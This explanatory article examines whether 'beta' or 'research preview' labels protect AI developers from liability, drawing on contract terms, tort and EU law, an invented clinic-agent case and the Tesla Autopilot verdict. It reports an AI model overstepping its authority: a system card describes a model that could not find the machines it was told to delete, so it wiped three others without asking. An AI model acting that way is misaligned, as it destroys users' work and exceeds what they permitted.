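# Should early-stage or beta labels shield AI developers from liability for foreseeable harms?

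## What does an early-stage label say, and how does a developer become liable?

An early-stage label is any public statement that a product is unfinished, such as "beta", "preview", "research preview" or "experimental". AI developers, the companies that train or build AI systems and release them, attach such labels to chatbots, to models that other firms build into their own software, and to agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files with little supervision. The label usually comes with contract terms that supply the product "as is", meaning the developer makes no promises about its quality. If the product then injures someone or destroys something valuable, the people involved may disagree about whether the label changes who pays. The dispute matters most when the harm was foreseeable, which means a reasonable developer would have anticipated that general kind of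 harm, even if nobody could have predicted its exact course.

### From test versions to public betas

The software industry took the word "beta" from IBM. By the 1950s, IBM used "A" test for a check before a new product was announced, "B" test for one before manufacture began and "C" test for one before general sale. Customers had no part in the "B" test; IBM called a trial with customers a "field test". IBM dropped the letters in the 1960s, but by then other companies had adopted them and changed their meaning. Alpha software now means an early version that the developer's own staff test, and it may crash, lose data or lack planned features. Beta software has its main features but still contains known and unknown bugs, and the developer gives it to outsiders partly so that they will find them. One or more release candidates may follow, and then the finished version, called a stable release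 or "general availability".

A beta tester in this scheme was a volunteer who reported faults and perhaps got a discount on the finished product. Developers soon found that people would pay to test unfinished software. In the early 1980s, buyers paid $49.95 for a "pioneer edition" of the WordVision word processor, and in 2000 Apple released a boxed public beta of the Mac OS X operating system. Once software moved to the web, companies could change a service every day without shipping anything, and some products stayed in beta for years.

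In the best-known case, Google launched Gmail as a beta in 2004 and kept the label until July 2009. By then, 1.75 million businesses used Google Apps, the suite that included Gmail, according to Google's *Paving the road to Apps adoption in large enterprises* (2009). Google was charging businesses $50 per user for the suite's premier edition while its main parts were still officially in testing. Google conceded that it removed the label to attract business customers and that Gmail had reached no particular milestone in development, according to the Associated Press's *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (2009). The label had deterred businesses, but it apparently bothered the many people who used Gmail for private mail less.

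Google's staff gave different accounts of what "beta" had meant. A spokesperson told Torrens (2009), in *Google Apps Gets Serious, Drops Beta Tag*, that the company had "a unique definition of the term beta", meaning products that met very high internal standards. A director of product management admitted to the New York Times, in remarks reprinted by The Next Web, that Google had lacked "a consistent set of policies or definitions around beta". A judge deciding what a Gmail user in 2007, for example, should have understood by "beta" would have had little guidance.

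### How AI developers use the labels

AI developers now publish definitions of their early-stage labels, which is an improvement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines two stages on its help page *Available beta and research preview features*. Research previews are "earlier in development" and likely to change substantially, while betas are "stable enough for regular use". Anthropic warns that performance and reliability may vary in both, and that it withdraws some features instead of finishing them.

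Cowork, an Anthropic agent that reads, edits and creates files in a folder the user picks, went through these stages quickly. Anthropic opened it as a research preview to subscribers of one paid plan on 12 January 2026, extended it to a cheaper plan four days later, and declared it generally available on 9 April, according to the company's *Release notes* (2026). In its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic said it was releasing the agent early to learn what people would use it for. It also warned that Claude can take "potentially destructive actions (such as deleting local files)" if told to, and might misread an instruction. Paying customers were therefore using the preview on their own files, with a fairly specific warning. Anthropic has since applied the beta label to a feature with higher stakes, launched in November 2026, that links a user's bank, loan and investment accounts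 to Claude.

Google has changed what it means by "preview". Around the end of 2024, on its *Experimental models* page, Google classed experimental models as previews "as defined in the Terms" and told software firms not to use them in production, meaning in live service to real customers. By October 2026 it was telling software firms that a preview model "may be used for production", and that experimental models typically are not suitable for it. The products it then listed with "preview" in their technical names included an agent that plans tasks, runs code, manages files and browses the web inside an isolated computing environment.

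Price is also a poor guide to a product's maturity. Neowin reported that OpenAI offered its workspace agents to businesses and schools as a research preview that was free until 6 May 2026, with charges after that.

In June 2026, OpenAI used "preview" in yet another sense, to describe who had access to a family of models called GPT-5.6. According to its launch safety report, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI called the safeguards its most robust yet and planned a general release within weeks.

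The same document gives an unusually clear record of a developer finding a fault before general release. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, continue past coding sessions by OpenAI staff in a simulated environment. An automated monitor then graded the final step for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than the previous model had, though OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates were low. OpenAI defines level 3 as behaviour "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting stored data without asking. In one case during real internal use, an employee authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and wiped those. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. This is an alignment failure,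 in which an AI system pursues something its developer and users did not want, rather than merely lacking skill.

In its safety report for the general release, OpenAI described the same tendency to exceed the user's intent. The company then acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Those users had switched on a mode that gives the model full access to the computer, and the deletions came from a mishandled directory setting, so they look more like mistakes than cases of the model exceeding the user's intent. Still, users could not tell from the removal of the "preview" label whether this hazard had gone.

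### A clinic loses its appointments

Suppose a developer releases a free email and scheduling agent as a "research preview". In the developer's own tests before release, the agent took a destructive shortcut in 1 run out of 200. A clinic signs up and accepts the terms. A receptionist tells the agent to clear a backlog of scheduling requests, and the agent does so by deleting the clinic's appointments. A patient misses a treatment as a result and becomes seriously ill. The patient never saw the label, never accepted any terms, and may not have known that the clinic used an AI system.

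The case and its failure rate are invented. If each run has an independent 1 in 200 chance of a destructive shortcut, the probability of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which passes one half at 139 runs. A clinic that uses the agent once every working day reaches 139 runs in about seven months. If 10,000 customers each use it once a day, the developer should expect about 50 destructive shortcuts daily, even though any single user would consider them rare. Most would do little damage.

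### Contract, negligence and defective products

The clinic and the patient can bring different claims because private law has two main sources of liability. Contract law enforces promises between the parties who made them. The clinic has a contract with the developer, so it can claim that the agent fell short of what the developer promised, subject to the contract's exclusions. Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on any agreement. People and companies owe others certain duties because their conduct can hurt them. The patient has no contract with the developer, so they must rely on tort law.

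Negligence is the most general tort. The patient must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. What counts as reasonable depends on how likely the harm was, how bad it could be, and how burdensome a precaution would have been. The test result matters a great deal because it means the developer knew of the shortcuts. The developer could perhaps have made the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, or kept deleted appointments recoverable for a month. If such measures were easy to add, releasing the agent without them looks careless. If they would have made the agent useless, the developer has a stronger defense.

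Under strict liability the patient need not prove carelessness. The main form that concerns AI developers is product liability, which makes a manufacturer answer for injuries that a defective product causes. American law sorts defects into three kinds:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the intended design in a particular unit, such as a cracked bottle or, for software, a corrupted copy.
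- A **design defect** is a danger built into every copy that the law holds the manufacturer should have designed out.
- A **warning defect** is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a risk that users would not otherwise recognise.

The clinic's agent fits the design category best because every customer runs the same model, with the same tendency to misbehave in 1 run out of 200, so the rare failures don't point to a faulty unit. A warning claim is also possible if the developer did not disclose its test results. "Strict" is something of a misnomer for both claims, because many American courts judge designs and warnings by what was reasonable, asking whether a feasible alternative design or a better warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The developer's knowledge therefore still matters. EU law applies a single test to all defects, which is whether the product is as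 safe as people are entitled to expect.

American courts have not settled whether software is a "product." In *AI Litigation Is Importing Nuclear Verdict Dynamics Into Software Cases*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), three lawyers at BakerHostetler, find judges increasingly willing to proceed without answering that question. (A "nuclear verdict" is an exceptionally large jury award.) The judges ask whether a single feature, such as a default setting, works like a safety mechanism or component in an ordinary product. Plaintiffs describe the harm as a foreseeable result of how the developer built, tested and marketed the system. Ulmer and colleagues give the example of an invented company whose user agreement describes its tool's output as informational only. The company's staff had debated how far to hedge the answers and chose directness because customers liked it. The plaintiffs who sue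 the company plead a classic design defect. A developer that tested its agent, saw the deletions and released it anyway would face a similar complaint.

Whichever theory the patient uses, causation has two parts. First, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the defect or carelessness. Here, that means showing that the patient would have attended if the appointment had stayed in the diary, and that the treatment would have worked. The developer will contest both points. Second, the injury must be close enough to the wrong for the law to attribute it to the developer, which also depends on foreseeability. The developer may argue that the clinic broke the chain of causation by keeping no backup and failing to notice an empty diary. That argument tends to fail when the other party's lapse was predictable, and it is very predictable that busy receptionists will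 not check an automated tool. A court may instead divide the damages between developer and clinic.

The clinic is a user, and the patient is a bystander, meaning someone harmed by a product they didn't buy, operate or agree to anything about. Courts in the United States and the EU let bystanders bring product liability claims. Users often have more trouble with these claims because they accepted the terms, they may have ignored a warning, and many American courts leave purely financial losses, such as a clinic's missed fees, to contract law. The patient might also sue the clinic, which may then try to recover part of the damages from the developer.

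### Four ways a label could matter

The words "research preview" could enter the clinic case as a **contract term**. A label on a web page promises and excludes very little on its own. It has more effect when the terms define it, as Google's did with "Preview", and attach consequences to it, such as no warranty, a cap on damages, or a ban on certain uses. Such a disclaimer can bind the clinic, within limits that vary by place and are stricter for bodily injury, but the patient did not agree to any of these terms.

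The label could also serve as a **warning**, whose value depends on what a reader learns from it. A receptionist who reads "research preview" would expect glitches and changing menus, but would hardly expect to lose the whole appointment book. A sentence like Anthropic's about deleted files at least identifies that danger. A good warning to the clinic might have protected the patient indirectly, by prompting staff to keep a copy of the appointment book. If they did not, the warning might also shift some of the blame to the clinic.

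Lawyers on either side could offer the label as **evidence of what the developer knew or could have known**. The developer would argue that it shows the technology was new and its faults still undiscovered, which matters because both EU and American law have defences tied to the state of knowledge. The patient's lawyer would reply that a company that calls its product unfinished must expect faults, and would produce the test results. On these facts the patient has the stronger argument, because the developer had already found the fault and the label doesn't change that.

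Finally, the developer might cite the label to claim an **exemption from a statute**. Some laws exempt research and testing, or apply only to products that a company has placed on the market, and a developer may argue that a preview is still a test. That argument is weak for the clinic's agent, because EU law treats a product as placed on the market when a company first supplies it there in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, and this developer supplied its agent to any clinic that signed up.

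## Can an "as is" clause take away a claim for injury?

An "as is" clause can take away most of the clinic's claim for its own financial losses. It generally can't take away a claim for bodily injury, and it doesn't bind the patient. Adding a beta label weakens business customers' claims much more than consumers' claims, which it barely affects.

### How the clauses work

A software licence usually limits the developer's liability in four ways. First, the developer refuses to give warranties, which are promises about the product. American sales law reads two promises into a sale even if the seller never made them. The goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose, and they must suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knows of it and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. The words "as is" cancel both promises. Without those words, the clinic could argue that a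 scheduling agent that can't keep a schedule is unfit for its ordinary purpose.

The developer also excludes some kinds of loss, mainly "indirect" or "consequential" ones. A direct loss is roughly the value of the service that failed. Consequential losses include the fees a clinic doesn't earn while its appointment book is empty. Developers often also exclude lost data, one of the more likely results of an agent misbehaving.

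A cap then limits any remaining damages, often to what the customer paid over the previous six or twelve months. Finally, under an indemnity, the customer promises to reimburse the developer if someone else sues.

Beta clauses, which are routine in software contracts, tighten these limits for unfinished products. Law Insider's *Common use of Beta Services Clause in Contracts* reproduces one standard wording from 32 contracts. The seller offers the beta free of charge, "not for production use", and accepts no liability for "any harm or damage". These terms are fairly reasonable for a customer trying out free software on the side. They are harder to defend when customers pay for an AI preview, or when the developer has said they may use it in production.

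### What AI developers' terms provide

OpenAI supplies even its finished consumer products "as is". Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and require an indemnity only from businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are stricter as written. The company also excludes liability for direct losses, "even if the damages are foreseeable", and asks individual users to indemnify it against claims arising from their use.

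Anthropic's British customers get a different contract, in which Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses up to a cap and does not limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The products are the same, so the difference presumably comes from British law.

Business customers get somewhat better terms. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, and lifts its liability cap for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap both sides' liability at the same amount, and the cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability.

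However, these business customers lose the most when a product carries a beta label. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a much lower cap for anything in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, "despite anything to the contrary" in the agreement, so on its wording the clause also overrides the exception for gross negligence. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, has found this type of provision on 281 platforms. Consumers lose less, because the beta section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) repeats the "as is" wording and removes any indemnity from OpenAI but does not lower the consumer cap.

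| Contract | Usual cap on damages | Cap for a beta |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Same |
| Anthropic, US consumers | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Same |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | No liability |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less |

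Suppose a clinic pays Anthropic $50,000 a year. The clinic can recover up to $50,000 if a finished product fails, but only up to $1,000 if a beta fails. A clinic that has used only a free preview has paid no fees, so its cap is zero.

Other developers follow the same pattern. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that EU consumers accepted in November 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and the French chatbot Le Chat. All six providers disclaimed warranties and made users solely liable for the chatbot's output, including towards third parties. Only Google avoided the phrase "as is". Its general terms had used the phrase in 2023 and capped its liability at $200 or the fees paid, whichever was greater, according to Fortnow and Kim in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*. Pandit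 and colleagues also note that after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexual abuse material involving children, X, the social network that offers Grok, reiterated that only users are responsible for outputs.

Nearly all of these terms apply only "to the extent permitted by law", or similar words. The phrase saves a clause that a court would otherwise strike out, but customers learn very little from it. Pandit and colleagues point out that ordinary consumers have no lawyer to work out which restrictions apply to them. Some may therefore give up a good claim because of a clause that no court would enforce.

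### What American courts enforce

American courts have enforced standard software licences for decades, even when customers saw the terms only after paying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held a buyer to terms packed inside the software box, because the buyer could have read them and returned the product.

*Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000) is closer to the clinic's case. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The licence limited damages to the price of the software. An internal memo showed that Timberline had learned of the bug months earlier, and it had apparently sent a newer version to some other customers who had run into it. The Washington Supreme Court enforced the limit anyway, so Mortenson bore nearly all of the loss.

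The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have largely adopted for sales of goods, explains much of this. Section 2-316 lets sellers disclaim implied warranties in conspicuous language such as "as is", but they can't disclaim an express promise. If the developer had advertised that its agent always asks before deleting anything, the clinic could sue on that statement. A salesperson's spoken promise would be harder to use, as Fortnow and Kim explain, because the contract usually provides that the written terms are the whole agreement. Courts have not settled whether online AI services are "goods", but they often apply the Code by analogy.

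Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce it. The section presumes that limiting these damages is unconscionable when consumer goods cause bodily injury, but not when the loss is commercial.

*Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) shows why courts treat injuries differently from other losses. A man bought a car whose steering failed ten days after delivery, injuring his wife. The fine print limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing defective parts. New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the limit, partly because all the big carmakers used the same form, so buyers could not get better terms elsewhere. The same argument could be made about AI, since Pandit and colleagues found that all six AI providers disclaim warranties.

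*Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) concerned a research hospital that admitted patients only if they released it from liability for negligence. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid. It gave weight to the public importance of the service, the hospital's much stronger bargaining position, its use of a standard form, and the lack of any option to pay more for protection against negligence. The release was invalid despite the hospital's research purpose, which weakens the argument that calling a product a "research preview" excuses its developer. But not every AI product is as essential as a hospital, and courts have upheld releases for optional activities such as dangerous sports.

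The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, has a simpler rule for defective products. Under section 18, disclaimers and waivers do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim against the seller of a new product for harm to persons. If an agent's defect physically injures a user who clicked "I agree", the user can still claim full damages, provided the court accepts that the agent is a product. However, OpenAI's consumer terms could send that claim to a private arbitrator instead of a jury, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account.

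Section 18 does not help the clinic, which suffered no bodily harm. The clinic might sue in tort to avoid the contract, but under the **economic loss rule**, courts in most states reject tort claims for purely financial loss from a defective product. They reason that a buyer can protect itself against such losses by negotiating the contract terms or price, or by buying insurance, whereas tort law exists mainly to protect people and their property from physical harm.

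The clinic could reply that the agent destroyed the appointment book, which is separate from the agent itself. Tort law does cover damage to a customer's other property, but whether that includes digital records is unsettled in many states. Even if the clinic won that point, a liability cap could still limit what it recovers. Anthropic's commercial cap, for example, applies to tort claims too, and section 18 protects only people.

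The clinic may have a better chance if it can show fraud or wilful injury. California law governs OpenAI's consumer contracts and Anthropic's American business contracts, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids terms that excuse a company's own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied that rule to terms that limit damages for wilful injury, as well as to those that exclude them completely. Releasing an agent with a known failure rate of 1 in 200 is probably not wilful injury, since the developer did not want the appointments deleted. But if the clinic had asked about deletions and the developer had hidden the test result, the clinic could plausibly allege fraud.

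### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under EU law, a contract cannot take away a claim for injury. Article 15 of Directive 2024/2853, the new product liability law, forbids any contract term or national law that limits or excludes a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which governs earlier products, has a similar ban on contractual exclusions but does not mention software.

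Article 15 protects only claims that the directive creates, and only people, not companies, can bring them. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If an AI product deleted a clinic's appointment book, the clinic would have to rely on its contract and on national law, because the book is professional data. A patient injured as a result of the deletion could bring a claim that no "as is" clause can reduce, but would still have to prove defect and causation.

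For other losses, consumers can turn to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair begins with terms that limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury. Pandit and colleagues think that AI providers' current terms are probably not in good faith. They argue that the terms make users answer for outputs even though the provider builds the model, adds hidden instructions to the user's request and gives users no guidance on controlling the result. This reading is sensible, but national courts would have to apply it clause by clause. The directive protects only consumers, so it does not help the clinic either.

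The United Kingdom's main rule is similar. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, for business contracts, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015, for consumer contracts, bar companies from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. For other losses, a British clinic could ask a court whether a standard-form cap on liability was reasonable. A free product and a clear warning would help the developer show that it was, though the undisclosed test result would count against the developer.

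### People who never agreed

A contract binds the people who make it, so the clinic can't sign away its patients' rights. In *Henningsen*, the court let the injured wife recover damages even though she had not signed the contract for the car. The same reasoning protects the patient, and an arbitration clause in the clinic's contract normally can't keep the patient out of court either.

Disclaimers can still affect bystanders indirectly. A court may treat a disclaimer as a warning to the clinic or as evidence of how readers would understand a chatbot's statements. A Georgia court did the latter in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*.

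Indemnities matter more, because they can change who pays in the end. If the patient sues the developer and wins, the developer may try to recover the money from the clinic. Anthropic's business customers promise to cover third-party claims "related to" their inputs, and a developer with that clause could argue that the patient's claim relates to the receptionist's instruction. OpenAI's business customers make a similar promise about their content, and OpenAI also makes users responsible for supervising its agents and for the actions those agents take on their behalf. American courts tend to read an indemnity narrowly when a company uses it to pass on the cost of its own negligence, so the developer might well fail. Even so, the clinic would be taking a serious risk for a free product, and in Anthropic's business contract the cap on damages does not apply to the customer's indemnity.

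If the patient sues the clinic instead, and the clinic seeks a contribution from the developer, the developer will invoke the cap. Under a beta clause like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the clinic could have to pay all the damages, even if a court would have blamed the developer for most of the harm. The patient receives the same compensation either way, but the developer has much less reason to fix the agent if the clinic pays.

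### Should courts enforce these terms for AI?

Fortnow, a computer scientist, and Kim, a law professor, think courts should stop enforcing standard-form terms for AI products, except those that permit and limit use of the software. They also want product liability law to cover all AI systems, whether or not a court would call them products, and they favour strict liability when the systems malfunction.

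Part of Fortnow and Kim's case applies to any online contract. Customers don't read the terms and can't negotiate them. In one experiment they cite, more than 95 percent of participants didn't read the contract. They argue that when a technology develops faster than the law, companies fill the gap with rules written for their own benefit. Fortnow and Kim call the result "the contracts trap".

The rest of their case is specific to AI and compares ChatGPT with Google Sheets, an online spreadsheet that Google also supplied "as is". The spreadsheet rarely miscalculates or loses data, so its users give up little by accepting the disclaimer. ChatGPT makes mistakes often enough for OpenAI to acknowledge them in its terms, and it produces content that the user did not write. The same disclaimer therefore shifts a much larger expected loss to the customer. Fortnow and Kim wrote about the models of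 2023. Models have become far more reliable since, but they also do more without supervision. An agent that takes a destructive shortcut in 1 run out of 200 is still much less dependable than a spreadsheet.

Defenders of the clauses reply that businesses can bargain over risk and price. A customer may prefer a cheap, early product with little protection to an expensive one with a guarantee. The customer may also be better able than the developer to prevent the loss, since it knows which records matter and can back them up. If courts ignored the cap, developers would have to charge every customer more to cover the worst losses of a few, or stop offering previews to small customers. Anthropic tells its consumers that it would not offer the services on these terms without the limits.

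The history of the terms gives this reply some support. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is". Anthropic had the broadest indemnity, which required business customers to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had followed the rules. Its current commercial indemnity is narrower, and in return Anthropic now protects paying customers against intellectual property claims. Customers, or competition for them, apparently improved the terms on copyright. But customers have not obtained similar protection against an agent that wipes their records, and even the copyright protection does not cover beta products.

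Bargaining also depends on information and leverage. The Future of Life Institute expected that small firms would probably lack the power to change a developer's terms, and would take on risks they did not understand. A large hospital group could ask for the developer's test results, negotiate a higher cap and buy insurance for the rest. The clinic clicked through a standard form without knowing about the 1 in 200 failure rate, so it could not judge whether the free product was worth the risk. Fortnow and Kim's argument is therefore much more convincing for the clinic than for the hospital group. The patient had no part in either bargain, and the clinic's savings on software are no reason to reduce the patient's compensation.

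## Does a beta label count as a warning?

A developer that can't rely on its disclaimer may still argue that the label was a warning. The word "beta" is a poor warning on its own, because users learn from it that a product is unfinished but not how it might hurt them. Even a manufacturer that gives a good warning is often still liable if it could reasonably have built a safer product. A label can still reduce what the developer pays by lowering expectations or shifting some of the blame to a user who ignored it. The fullest test so far involves Tesla, which for years sold driver-assistance software with features marked "beta".

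### What a warning must do

An adequate warning names the danger, reaches someone who can prevent the harm, and leaves that person able to act. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla*, gives Florida's version of the test. A manufacturer must make the harmful consequences apparent, forcefully enough that a reasonable person would take care in proportion to the danger. Judges also consider the warning's placement and how likely it was to reach foreseeable users. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of dangers that are obvious or already known to the user.

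Users can't learn from the word "beta" what the danger is or what to do about it. Florida courts distinguish warnings from instructions, so even "Keep your hands on the wheel" is only an instruction unless the manufacturer adds what could happen to a driver who lets go.

Many of the people at risk also never see a label on a sign-up page. At the clinic whose scheduling agent deletes appointments, the manager who opened the account may have seen the words "research preview", but the receptionist who gives the agent its tasks may not have. A manufacturer can sometimes satisfy its duty to warn by warning a go-between, such as a prescribing doctor or an employer, if it can reasonably count on them to act on the warning. A developer that had told the clinic plainly about the deletions could use this argument against the patient.

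A receptionist who knows that the agent may delete appointments can export the appointment book every evening or withdraw the agent's permission to delete. If the receptionist knows only that the agent is a "preview", they can stop using it or watch everything it does, but an agent that needs constant watching is of little use. The patient whose appointment may be deleted can't take precautions in either case.

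### Why a warning can't replace a safer design

Even if the developer had warned the clinic perfectly, the patient could still claim that the agent had a design defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (section 2, comment l) requires a manufacturer to adopt a safer design if that design is reasonable and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The American Law Institute reasons that some users never see a warning, and others forget it or get distracted.

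The Institute's previous *Restatement*, from 1965, was more favorable to manufacturers. It let a seller assume that users would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. Courts in some states still give warnings more weight than comment l does.

*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998) shows how far the newer rule can go. A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tire exploded. A label on the tire warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the manufacturer's liability, because competitors already used a design that could have prevented the explosion. A beta label gives users less warning than the tire label did, because it doesn't name the danger or tell them what to avoid.

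The clinic example shows why comment l matters for software. With 10,000 daily users, the agent would take about 50 destructive shortcuts a day. If a clear warning led half the customers to keep backups, about 25 shortcuts a day would still permanently destroy records. If the developer instead kept deleted records for a month and customers recovered 95 percent of them, only two or three would. A developer that could have added this feature cheaply would struggle to defend a warning as a substitute. If no reasonable fix existed, the warning would matter much more.

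### Expectations and the user's share of the blame

A beta label helps a developer more where courts ask what consumers expect. Florida has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, courts look for a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

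An ordinary consumer presumably expects less of a beta than of a finished product, so the label could defeat a claim about a crash or a lost draft. It is a weaker defense against claims about severe or unusual harms, such as wiped files. Consumers also form expectations from the product's name, advertisements and price. Under the risk-utility test, the developer would still have to explain why it left out a cheap safeguard.

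The EU's single test for defects also relies on expectations, but the public's rather than the particular buyer's. Under Article 7 of Directive 2024/2853, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's labelling and instructions, so a "beta" label is relevant evidence, but they must also consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's recitals, warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. The recitals also count some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, so a developer selling in Europe has to plan for users who stop checking its product's output.

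A label may also help the developer blame the user. Under **assumption of risk**, people who knew of a specific danger and freely chose to face it may lose some or all of their claim. A user who clicked past the word "beta" probably didn't know of any specific danger, so the developer would need a more precise warning to use this defense. Under **comparative fault**, the jury assigns each side a percentage of the blame, and an injured user's damages are reduced by the user's share. In many states, a user who bears more than half of the blame gets nothing.

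Bystanders such as the patient have usually done nothing wrong, but they can still lose money because a user was at fault. In states such as Florida, each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share of the damages, so a bystander has to collect the rest from the user, who may not have it. The EU's rule is better for bystanders. Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability can't be reduced on the ground that a third party helped cause the damage, although the injured person's own fault can still reduce it.

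### Tesla's beta and the crash at Key Largo

Tesla introduced Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, as a beta feature in 2015. Autopilot combines Autosteer with a cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and the driver has to supervise both. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2016 that Autopilot was not beta software in the normal sense, because Tesla tested every release extensively. According to Musk, Tesla used the word partly to warn drivers against complacency, and would drop it once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle.

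On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, on the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, reports that he was on the phone to an airline. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit with the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped the phone and bent down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

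Tesla had put detailed warnings in the owner's manual. It told drivers to use Autosteer "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", and mentioned the risk of injury or death. But the manual was an electronic document on the car's touchscreen, and McGee hadn't read it. The software also let drivers turn Autopilot on where Tesla had told them not to, including on this two-lane country road. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. General Motors already did so with its rival system.

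The car disabled Autopilot when McGee repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla called this a "strikeout", but a driver could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the final trip. Tesla recorded this behaviour but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

Tesla's marketing gave a very different impression from its manual. In a 2016 video, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk said the cars had "superhuman sensors" and, two days before the crash, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a Tesla survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

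### What the courts decided

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to reject the warning claim before trial, arguing that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a jury could find that drivers did not know about it. An AI developer might similarly argue that everyone knows betas have bugs, but on Bloom's reasoning, a court should ask whether users knew that the developer's agent might delete their records.

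Bloom also held that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, because Tesla didn't mention injury or death in them. The manual's wording appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", but jurors could decide that Tesla had made it too hard to find. This mattered because a warning claim normally fails under Florida law if the user never read the warning, unless the manufacturer is to blame for that. The design claim also went to the jury.

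In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists $19.5 million of that share for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. McGee had already settled with both victims. Under the EU's rule on third parties, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole $129 million if a court had found the car defective, but the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

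In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to reverse the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued, among other things, that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

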